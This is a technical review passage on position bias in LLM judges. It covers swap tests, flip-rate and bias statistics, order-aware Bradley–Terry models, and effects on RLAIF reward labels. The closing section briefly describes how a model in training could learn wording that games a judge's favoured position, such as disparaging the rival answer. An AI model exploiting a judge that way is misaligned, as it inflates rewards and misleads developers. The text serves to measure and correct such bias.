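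Where exact invariance lowers quality too much, as it did on Books, the operator can combine two partial defences. A secret shuffle on the server stops the client from choosing the order, and training the ranker with the consistency penalty reduces what the client can gain from a lucky shuffle. The combination still takes only one run per request. None of these studies tested it, so it would need to pass the full attack test before the operator relied on it.

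## Checking and correcting position bias in pairwise judges

An LLM judge that compares two answers is a ranker with two candidates. A pair has only two orders, so an auditor can try both with one extra call.

Researchers noticed position bias as soon as they began using language models as judges. In 2023, the paper that introduced MT-Bench, a set of conversations for comparing chatbots, measured how often a verdict changed when the two answers swapped places. The same year, Wang and colleagues proposed correcting the bias by asking the judge in both orders and combining the results. Models are much better now, but swapping the answers is still the way to test for position bias.

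### The swap test and its two statistics

The auditor asks the judge which answer is better with answer A first, then asks again with B first and everything else unchanged. The auditor must then convert each verdict from a position to an answer. If the judge replies "the first one" both times, it has chosen A and then B, so its verdict changed with the order. If the judge can also declare a tie, a tie in one order should remain a tie in the other.

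Suppose the auditor runs the judge on 100 pairs, each in both orders. In 80 pairs the same answer wins both times, in 15 the judge picks whichever answer is first, and in 5 it picks whichever is second. The verdict changes in 20 pairs, so the position flip rate is 20%. Each of the 80 stable pairs gives the first position one win, and each of the 15 gives it two. The first position therefore wins 110 of the 200 judgements, or 55%. The directional bias is the distance from 50%, here 0.05.

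Now suppose the 20 unstable pairs split 10 and 10. The flip rate is still 20%, but each position wins half the judgements and the directional bias is zero. In general, if the judge follows the first position in $F$ pairs out of $N$ and the second in $S$ pairs:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{F+S}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{directional bias} = \frac{F-S}{2N}$$

The difference matters when someone can influence the order. Suppose the pairs compare two equally good chatbots, and each wins 40 of the 80 stable pairs. A developer who always lists its own chatbot first wins 55 comparisons with the 15/5 judge and 50 with the 10/10 judge. But a developer who can try both orders for each pair and report the better result wins 60 with either judge. Directional bias is therefore the right measure when a party can only hold a fixed position, and the flip rate is right when it can choose the order for each pair.

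The size of the directional bias cannot exceed half the flip rate. Auditors can use this limit to check published figures quickly, provided they exclude ties from the calculation. Otherwise, an unbiased judge that calls a tie 10% of the time would pick the first answer in only 45% of its judgements and appear to have a bias of 0.05.

### Repeatable judges can still be biased

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) contains the largest set of measurements, about 541,000 judgements collected from 21 judges in March and April 2026. On MT-Bench, directional bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, so one position won about 69% of Qwen's judgements. The paper reports only the size of the bias, not which position each judge favoured.

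Qwen 3 8B was also the most repeatable judge in the study, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125. High repeatability does not rule out bias, since a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable and as biased as possible. Rerunning identical prompts measures noise, so an operator who does only that will not detect such a bias.

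Norman and colleagues recommend that anyone whose judge scores above 0.95 on repeatability also check that its directional bias is below 0.10. That is a sensible minimum, but the flip rate also needs a limit, because a judge that flipped on half of all pairs would pass this check if its flips were evenly split.

Small differences in their bias figures probably mean little. Llama 3.3 70B has a reported bias of 0.057 on MT-Bench, which would require a flip rate of at least 11.4%, but its reported flip rate is 7.7%. Ties may explain the mismatch, since the paper's definition of bias doesn't mention excluding them, or the two figures may come from different runs. The researchers also turned off reasoning in seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the results don't describe those models with reasoning on.

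### The same judge on a different task

Claude Haiku 4.5 had a bias of only 0.041 in that study, but it almost always preferred the second position in *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026). *BayesJudge* showed three judges pairs of summaries of the same news article, drawn from a set of 1,000 pairs, and asked for a single letter: A, B, or C for a tie.

| Judge | Pairs whose verdict changed | Chose first both times | Chose second both times | Other changes |
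|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |
| GPT-4o mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |

The last column covers changes such as a win in one order and a tie in the other. If we count only the pairs in the two middle columns, Haiku's directional bias is about 0.40, roughly ten times what Norman and colleagues found.

The studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause. It may be that two summaries of one article tend to be more alike than two chatbots' answers to a question, or that a model replying with one letter can't compare the two texts in writing before choosing. Whatever the cause, a judge's published bias figure is a poor guide to its bias with another prompt and another kind of text, so operators need to run the swap test on their own pairs.

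The test should report both the directional preference and how often the verdict changes, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash is an example of why. Zhang, Meng and colleagues describe the model as effectively unaffected by position because they estimated its directional preference to be close to zero, but it still changed its verdict on 142 pairs.

### Close comparisons flip more often

Position affects shopping agents' choices most when the products are similar. A judge's flip rate should likewise depend on how many of its pairs are close in quality.

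Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, provide good evidence for this. They compared chatbot responses that were the same except for where an advertisement appeared, and asked eight judges six questions about each pair, all in one prompt. When the advertisement carried a "Sponsored" label, the judges changed their verdict on which advertisement was easier to notice in 22% of pairs on average, and their verdict on which they would be more likely to click in 42%. The texts and judges were the same for both questions, so the difference must come from the question. It is usually plain which advertisement stands out more, but much harder to tell which one someone would click.

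Averaged over all the questions, with and without the label, the judges changed 31.4% of their verdicts. The most stable judge, Grok 4.1, changed 24.4%. These figures include changes from a win to a tie, which Ai and colleagues count as flips. On overall preference, GPT-5.4 changed 13% of its verdicts with the label and 23% without it, but had almost no directional bias. Six of the other judges leaned towards the second version and one, Llama 4 Maverick, leaned towards the first.

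Whether a pair is close also depends on the judge's ability. Norman and colleagues repeated their swap test on JudgeBench, where judges must pick the objectively correct answer in subjects such as mathematics and coding. The median flip rate rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17%, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 7.7% to 25.3%, but the rate fell by about 40% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those two judges were right on about 96% of the JudgeBench items, compared with 66% for Llama. This is probably because a pair with one wrong answer isn't close for a judge that can spot the error, while a judge that can't spot it has little besides the order to base its choice on.

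### Long answers

Long answers could plausibly worsen position bias. By the time the model finishes reading the second answer, the first is thousands of tokens back, and there are many more points to compare.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured flips on creative writing averaging about 3,500 tokens and medical reviews averaging about 4,800 in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*. They counted a flip only when the judge chose the same position in both orders. The flip rate on creative writing ranged from 10.6% for Kimi K2.6 to 78.7% for GPT-4o mini, and on medical reviews from 21.1% for Qwen3-32B without reasoning to 55.6% for GPT-5.2. GPT-4o mini had flipped on only 12.7% of pairs in Norman and colleagues' MT-Bench test, where answers average under 200 tokens.

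That contrast suggests that length may cause flips, but the tasks differ in other ways too. Judging fiction is a matter of taste, so many of those pairs may have been close at any length, and Kimi's result shows that a judge can be fairly stable on long texts. Chen, Dong and colleagues tested whether judges became less accurate as texts got longer, and found that accuracy fell on some datasets but not on others. They didn't repeat the analysis for flips. The evidence that length itself causes flips is therefore much weaker than the evidence that closeness does.

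Turning on reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's flip rate from 16.0% to 21.3% on creative writing and from 21.1% to 37.8% on medical reviews. Wadi and Ma, however, found that more reasoning made shopping agents less sensitive to position. The effect evidently depends on the model or the task, so an operator shouldn't assume that using a reasoning model makes the swap test unnecessary.

### What to do when the two verdicts conflict

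After a swap test, some pairs have no clear winner. None of these studies compares the possible rules for handling such pairs on the same data, but an example shows how the rules differ. Suppose that out of 100 pairs, a new chatbot wins 48 in both orders, the old one wins 32 in both orders, and the other 20 get conflicting verdicts when the order is swapped.

The operator can **call a tie** when the judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers. With half a point for each tie, the new chatbot scores 58%. Every pair still counts, and neither side gains from its position. Qin and colleagues use this rule for ranking passages, and it is a good default for comparing systems. It doesn't distinguish an inconsistent judge from two equally good answers, so the operator should publish the number of conflicts next to the score. A judge that produces 79% ties, as GPT-4o mini would on creative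 writing, provides little information about which answers are better.

**Discarding the pair** gives the new chatbot a score of 48 out of 80, or 60%. This always moves the score further from 50% than calling the pair a tie does, because it removes the pairs on which the judge could hardly tell the two chatbots apart. Discarding suits an operator who only needs reliable verdicts and doesn't mind that they are the easy ones, but it is a bad way to estimate how much better one system is than the other.

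**Averaging the scores** requires a judge that gives each answer a score or a probability. If answer A scores 8 to B's 6 in one order and 7 to B's 7.5 in the other, the verdicts conflict, but A wins with an average of 7.5 to B's 6.75. Averaging keeps information that would be lost by calling a tie, but it can also turn a trivial difference into a win, so a minimum margin is sensible.

**Repeating the comparison** helps when the judge's verdict varies in at least one of the two orders, and Vardasbi and colleagues' adaptive method exploits this variation. It can't help when the judge picks the first answer every time. Norman and colleagues cite studies in which judges gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% at temperature 1, so repeating a call at temperature 0 will mostly produce the same conflict between the two orders.

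Using several different judges isn't an easy fix either. Ai and colleagues combined their eight judges by majority vote, and the combined verdicts matched human verdicts 47.9% of the time with labelled advertisements, slightly less than the best single judge's 48.1%.

**Sending it to a person** is the most expensive option, and one person may not settle the question. Zhang, Meng and colleagues estimated how uncertain the right verdict was for each pair of summaries, and found that human raters disagreed about twice as much on the most uncertain fifth of pairs as on the least uncertain fifth. Part of that link is automatic, because the estimate used the raters' verdicts, and the researchers haven't tested the estimate as a way of choosing pairs for review. Still, pairs that confuse a judge plausibly divide people too, so an important decision may need several reviewers.

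Those reviewers should be able to call a tie. If they have to choose, 60 votes out of 100 for answer A could mean that 60 reviewers preferred A and 40 preferred B, or that 50 saw no difference and split evenly while the other 50 preferred A by 35 to 15.

Letting a judge declare a tie does not remove the need to swap the order of the candidates. Ai and colleagues told judges to choose "Tie" whenever they were uncertain. On overall preference, GPT-5.4 chose it in about 0.5% of cases, but its verdict depended on the order in 13% to 23%.

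### A stable verdict can still be wrong

Chen, Dong and colleagues score each pair in both orders and average the results, so a judge that picks by position on every pair gets exactly 50%. Combining their accuracy and flip figures gives an estimate of how often the stable verdicts, those that didn't change with the order, matched human preferences, assuming no ties or failed calls. On creative writing, Kimi K2.6 flipped on only 10.6% of pairs, but its stable verdicts matched human preferences only about 57% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash flipped on 62% of pairs, but its stable verdicts matched about 72% of the time.

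The DeepSeek figures are rough because they come from only about 100 pairs. But an operator choosing between these two judges by flip rate alone would pick Kimi, while one who can discard conflicting verdicts might do better with DeepSeek. A swap test can rule out a judge, but choosing a good one also requires comparing its verdicts with human verdicts.

### Estimating the order effect with a Bradley–Terry model

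Judging every pair in both orders doubles the number of judgements, and sometimes it is too late to do so because the judgements have already been collected with each pair shown in only one order. If the goal is to rank a group of chatbots rather than to settle individual pairs, a statistical model can estimate the effect of order and remove it.

The Bradley–Terry model gives each candidate a score, and the difference between two scores determines how likely one is to beat the other. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, use a version with an order term for each judge:

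$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = s_i - s_j + a\,b$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the judge prefers candidate $i$ to candidate $j$, $s_i$ and $s_j$ are their scores, and $a$ is 1 if $i$ comes first and −1 if it comes second. The order term $b$ is positive if the judge favours the first position and negative if it favours the second.

Suppose $i$'s score is 0.5 higher than $j$'s and $b$ is 1. The right-hand side is 1.5 when $i$ comes first and −0.5 when it comes second, so $i$ wins 82% of the time from the first position and 38% from the second. Without the order term, $i$ would win 62% of the time, but averaging the two orders gives 60%. Cai and colleagues prove that averaging always moves the probability towards 50%, though it never changes which candidate is ahead. The shift is larger when the order effect is stronger, so with $b$ at 2 the average would be 55%.

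The model can often estimate $b$ even if no pair appears in both orders. Suppose a judge sees chatbot A before B, B before C, and C before A. Adding the three equations leaves only $3b$, because each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

This fails for one design that is easy to adopt by accident. If an operator compares new chatbots only with a fixed set of old ones and always puts the new one first, no amount of data can distinguish a preference for the first position from the new chatbots being better. Showing even some of the pairs in both orders solves the problem, as does randomising which chatbot comes first.

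Ai and colleagues add ties to the model. With $v = e^{s}$ as each candidate's strength, the probability that the candidate in the first position wins is

$$P(\text{first wins}) = \frac{v_1 e^{\delta}}{v_1 e^{\delta} + v_2 + \nu\sqrt{v_1 v_2 e^{\delta}}}$$

where $\delta$ is the order term and $\nu$ sets how often the judge calls a tie. For two equal candidates, the odds of first against second are $e^{\delta}$. On overall preference with labelled advertisements, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a $\delta$ of −0.87, so it would pick the second of two equal versions in about 70% of the verdicts that weren't ties. For GPT-5.4, $\delta$ was −0.04, which makes the figure 51%. Order terms from different papers may be on different scales. The one in *BayesJudge*, for example, has to be doubled before it can be compared with these.

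### When the model beats swapping

Cai and colleagues tested their method on three collections of human preferences, using five judges that were sensitive to order. In the hardest conditions, only 5% of the comparisons appeared in the swapped order, and one of these conditions also included eight artificial judges that decided purely by position. A ranking that ignored order predicted human preferences markedly worse under these conditions, while the model with an order term stayed stable. This suggests that an operator with 10,000 one-sided judgements could get much of the benefit of repeating them all in the swapped order by repeating only 500.

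The model adds less when both orders are already available for every pair, because the effect of order then largely cancels out of the ranking. Cai and colleagues note that averaging in this case often behaves like a simple rescaling of the scores.

An order term also cannot correct an individual verdict. It assumes that position has the same effect on every pair, so it would be close to zero for a judge like the one Vardasbi and colleagues found, which favoured the first candidate about as often as the last. When the outcome of a particular pair matters, the operator has to run the judge on that pair in both orders.

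Removing the order effect doesn't make a judge agree with people. Ai and colleagues allowed for order, then expressed preferences for the four advertisement positions as shares that add up to 1. The share for placing a labelled advertisement after the answer was 0.85 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.36 for human readers. To address such differences, Cai and colleagues use a limited number of human comparisons to adjust the judges' combined ranking.

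Ai and colleagues instead trained a small judge, Qwen3-8B, on human verdicts, showing it each comparison in both orders. Before training, when advertisements were labelled, it matched 78% of the human verdicts that favoured the second version but only 20% of those that favoured the first. After training, it matched 67% and 49%, and it was more accurate overall than all eight larger judges. The 18-point gap suggests that training on both orders reduced the judge's bias towards the second position but didn't remove it, so a trained judge still needs the swap test.

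## What position bias does to AI preference labels and rewards

Developers also use LLM judges to train other models. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a judge compares pairs of answers, and the model in training learns to write the kind of answer the judge prefers. The judge's position bias can therefore affect the trained model's behaviour, and the size of the effect depends largely on how the training pipeline orders the answers.

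### From a verdict to a reward

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) describes a standard procedure for getting preference labels from an LLM. The judge, a version of Google's PaLM 2, reads a Reddit post and two summaries and must answer "1" or "2" to indicate which is better. The pipeline records the probability the judge gives each answer. If these are 80% and 20%, the preference label is 0.8 for the first summary and 0.2 for the second.

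The labels then train a reward model, a separate network that gives a single answer a score $r$. If $q$ is the label for answer A, training minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -q \ln \sigma(r_A - r_B) - (1-q) \ln \sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a gap between scores into a probability. The loss is lowest when the gap is $\ln(q/(1-q))$, so a label of 0.8 pushes A's score towards 1.39 above B's, while a label of 0.6 pushes it towards only 0.41 above. In the last stage, the model being trained writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

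The reward model scores one answer at a time, so it can't learn to favour a position, but it can learn to favour traits that are more common among the answers in the favoured position. If the pipeline placed the answers at random, no trait should be consistently more common there, and position bias only adds errors to the labels. If the answers in that position all came from one model, the reward model may learn to give higher scores to that model's style.

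### Who decides which answer comes first

The pipeline's code normally sets the order of the answers. The model in training can't affect where its answer appears in the judge's prompt, and a company that supplies answers usually doesn't see the prompts or the verdicts. The developer who controls the order wants accurate labels, so they have little reason to favour one side.

One exception is a reference answer that always appears in the same position. Some pipelines use the judge's verdict as the reward, without a reward model. In the set-up that *RRC* (2026) describes, the prompt shows the newly written answer as "Response A", followed by a reference answer, and the reward is the probability that the judge picks A.

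The order can also come from a data file. Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset stores each pair as a chosen and a rejected reply, so a program that reads them in that order will always put the preferred reply first. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes this error in the first version of its own work. The evaluator, a small model trained to predict which reply people prefer, scored 94.9% on 8,552 pairs with the preferred reply always first. But when tested on both orders, it chose whichever reply came first for 75.8% of the pairs. Its accuracy in random order, calculated from these figures, would have been only about 57%.

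The first version included an order check that couldn't detect the problem. It swapped the replies in 100 pairs and found that the scores moved in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.94. Suppose a positive score means that the reply shown first is better, and three pairs score 3, 2.5 and 1.5 in one order and 1, 1.5 and 2.5 in the other. The correlation is a perfect −1, but the reply shown first wins every time. A constant bonus for one position doesn't affect the correlation, so a swap test has to count changed verdicts.

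Suppliers have the most control when the pipeline keeps the order in which answers were submitted. A company can then send pairs with its own model's answer in the first column, which sets the answer's position without access to the judge. An auditor can look for this by counting how often each source's answers came first, which should be close to half the time.

### What random placement and swapping each correct

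Suppose a judge picks the first answer regardless of quality in 30% of pairs. In the other 70%, it ignores order and picks the better answer 90% of the time. If the worse answer is always first, it wins all of the 30% and a tenth of the 70%, or 37% of pairs in total.

| How the pipeline orders 100 pairs | Judge calls | Labels kept | Wrong labels | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse answer always first | 100 | 100 | 37 | 37% |
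| Random order | 100 | 100 | 22 | 22% |
| Both orders, discarding pairs that flip | 200 | 70 | 7 | 10% |

Putting the answers in random order stops position bias from favoring one side. If two developers' answers are equally good, a developer whose answers always come first wins 65% of the comparisons, whereas each developer wins half when the order is random.

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) treats human labelling errors as random noise around the true reward, but says an AI judge adds an error that depends on the answer. More data doesn't cancel this error, and reinforcement learning maximises it along with the true reward. Placing the answers in random order makes the position error independent of the answer, so it averages out over many labels. This doesn't remove a preference for long answers, which depends on the text itself.

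The noise still weakens the training signal. If 22% of labels were wrong instead of 10%, the reward model would learn to score the better answer above the worse one by an average of 1.27 instead of 2.20.

Judging each pair in both orders removes most of the noise but takes twice as many judgments. Discarding the pairs whose verdicts flip loses many of the close comparisons, and the loss can be severe. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), a study of judges that compare edited images, qwen3.5 reversed 60.9% of its verdicts when the order was swapped, compared with 10.5% when the same order was repeated. Close comparisons matter in training because a model's answers to the same prompt are often similar.

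Averaging the verdicts from the two orders keeps the pairs whose verdict flips and gives them a label of about 0.5, which pushes the reward model to score the two answers equally. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) objects that averaging hides which comparisons the judge couldn't resolve, and it reports those pairs separately. A pipeline can train on the average and also log which pairs flipped.

Judging each pair in both orders isn't always the best use of a fixed budget. With 200 calls, the example's judge could label 200 pairs once in random order, giving 156 right labels and 44 wrong ones. Or it could label 100 pairs in both orders and keep 63 right labels and 7 wrong ones. The larger set carries about 48 bits of information and the smaller about 37. A single random order may therefore be better when new pairs cost almost nothing and the training method tolerates noise. If the developer has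 only 100 pairs, judging them in both orders is clearly better, because it gives 37 bits compared with 24 from judging them once.

### When a fixed order is the better choice

Many pipelines write several answers to the same prompt and reward each one for how far it exceeds the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If every answer is compared with the same reference answer from the same position, any constant bonus for that position is added to both every $r_i$ and $\mu$, so it cancels. If positions were instead assigned at random within the group, the example's judge would give some answers an average advantage of 30 percentage points over others by chance.

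Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this approach for Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. A judge compares each new answer with an anchor response. The pipeline uses the same order for every answer to a given prompt so that the bias cancels within that group of answers.

The cancellation is exact only if position helps every answer equally, and it probably helps more in close comparisons. A very strong bias also leaves little information about quality in the judge's verdicts. With a bias as strong as the one Zhang, Meng and colleagues found in Claude Haiku 4.5, most new answers would win regardless of quality if they were always placed in the favoured position.

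A developer also can't use the win rate from such a pipeline to measure progress. With the example's judge, a model exactly as good as its reference would appear to win 65% of the time when its answer is shown first. To measure progress, the developer needs separate comparisons in both orders.

### How published pipelines handle the bias

Lee and colleagues measured their judges' position bias before training with them. The large version of PaLM 2 picked the same position in both orders for 18% of pairs, the small version for 21% and the extra-small version for 56%. In those cases, the large version favoured the first summary 94% of the time, while the small version favoured the second 91% of the time and the extra-small version 99%. A developer who kept the summaries in a fixed order and switched from the large judge to a smaller one would have shifted the bias from the first summary to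 the second.

Lee and colleagues queried the judge in both orders and averaged the probabilities, so a summary given 0.8 in one order and 0.4 in the other got a label of 0.6. *HRLAIF* (2024) also averages scores from both orders. Lee and colleagues estimated that querying both orders cost 6 cents per label at GPT-4's 2023 prices, compared with 67 cents for a human label. Making more calls didn't always help, since averaging over 16 sampled explanations in each order lowered agreement with human preferences from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on the temperature.

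In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the judge itself to be less sensitive to order by rewarding it only when it picked the right answer in both orders. Rewarding consistency alone would not be enough, because a judge could be perfectly consistent by always choosing the longer answer.

The table shows their results for 8-billion-parameter judges on PPE Correctness, a test with known right answers. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of usable verdicts that were right. For the pointwise judge, the flips column shows ties instead.

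| Judge | Flips or ties | Right in both orders | Usable verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 44.1% | 30.2% | 54% |
| Trained on each pair in one random order | 36.7% | 38.3% | 61% |
| Trained on each pair in both orders | 36.8% | 39.1% | 62% |
| Rewarded only when right in both orders | 28.7% | 43.9% | 62% |
| Pointwise judge | 9.4% | 53.8% | 59% |

Showing the judge both orders in training hardly changed the flip rate on this test, but requiring it to be right in both orders reduced flips considerably. A pipeline that discards flipped verdicts would then keep 71 labels per 100 pairs instead of 63, with about the same error rate. The pointwise judge would keep more labels, with slightly more errors, and it also needs two calls per pair. More than a third of the usable verdicts on this test were wrong, so correcting for order is only part of getting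 good labels.

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge creative writing, then used it to train a writing model. They took the judge's initial training examples from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored the first text higher about 60% of the time. Of 1,000 pairs, they kept the 500 that Claude judged correctly in both orders, and included each one both ways round. Even after training on this balanced set, the judge favoured the second text.

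Reinforcement learning on balanced pairs then brought the judge's average preference for the first text close to 50%, but the preference still swung from one batch to the next. Giving more weight to correct verdicts that went against the batch's bias made these swings visibly smaller. For example, if 60% of the verdicts in a batch favour the first text, a correct verdict for the first text gets a weight of 0.8 and a correct verdict for the second gets 1.2.

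### Whether the bias reaches the trained model

There is much less evidence about models trained with these judges. Requiring a win in two votes instead of one raised the scores of Jia and colleagues' writing model from 8.29 to 8.35 on a public writing benchmark and from 3.84 to 3.86 on their own test. These gains are tiny, and Jia and colleagues don't say whether the two votes used opposite orders.

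Lee and colleagues trained two summarisers on labels from different judge prompts. The first prompt's labels agreed with human preferences 76.1% of the time, and the second's 78.0%. People preferred the second model's summaries 59% of the time, or 55% after a correction for length. This suggests that small improvements in labels can matter, but the improvement came from the prompt, since both sets of labels already averaged the two candidate orders. Label quality may not be the whole explanation either, because the reward model behind the preferred summaries predicted human preferences less accurately than the other.

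*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that reordering the answers changed one reward model's accuracy on an instruction-following test by 46.2 points. Its pipeline randomises answer order when collecting rewards, which also reduces bias in the trained model, according to the paper. The position test doesn't check that claim, because it compares judges rather than models trained with and without randomisation.

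Xu and colleagues showed in their rubric experiments that order can change which answer a judge rates highest. They suggest assessing how this kind of noise affects model training.

A direct test would be to train the same model three times with the same judge and the same pairs, once using a fixed order, once a random order and once an average of both orders, and then ask people to compare the results. No one seems to have run this experiment yet, so the size of the harm is uncertain. The case against always putting one source in the favoured position doesn't depend on the result.

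### How judges differ from product rankers

The same bias gives an attacker fewer opportunities in a training pipeline than in a ranking service that accepts lists from clients.

| | Judge in a training pipeline | Ranker that accepts a client's list |
|---|---|---|
| Possible orders | 2 | About $1.6 \times 10^{25}$ for 25 candidates |
| Who normally sets the order | The developer | The client |
| Who gains from a good position | A supplier whose answers win, if the order is fixed | Whoever profits from the promoted candidate |
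| Chance to retry | Usually none for the supplier | As many tries as the service allows |

A client with 25 candidates can keep searching for a better order, but a pair has only two orders, and anyone who knows which position the judge favours already knows the better one.

The incentives also differ, because a seller earns money from a higher rank, while a developer who biases the labels damages its own model. The risk of manipulation grows when a comparison also affects something else, such as which supplier gets paid or what win rate a developer can advertise.

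*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, warns that attackers may place their responses where a judge is likely to favour them. The survey does not measure this or cite an attack that did it. The warning is plausible for a pipeline that keeps the order of submission, but it hardly applies to one that randomises the order.

Reinforcement learning gives the model being trained an enormous number of tries, but these change only its text and not the order of the answers. If the model's answer always comes first, training could find wording that works only in that position, such as a disparaging remark about the answer that follows. Judging each pair in both orders makes such tricks less useful, but it doesn't stop tricks that work in either position.
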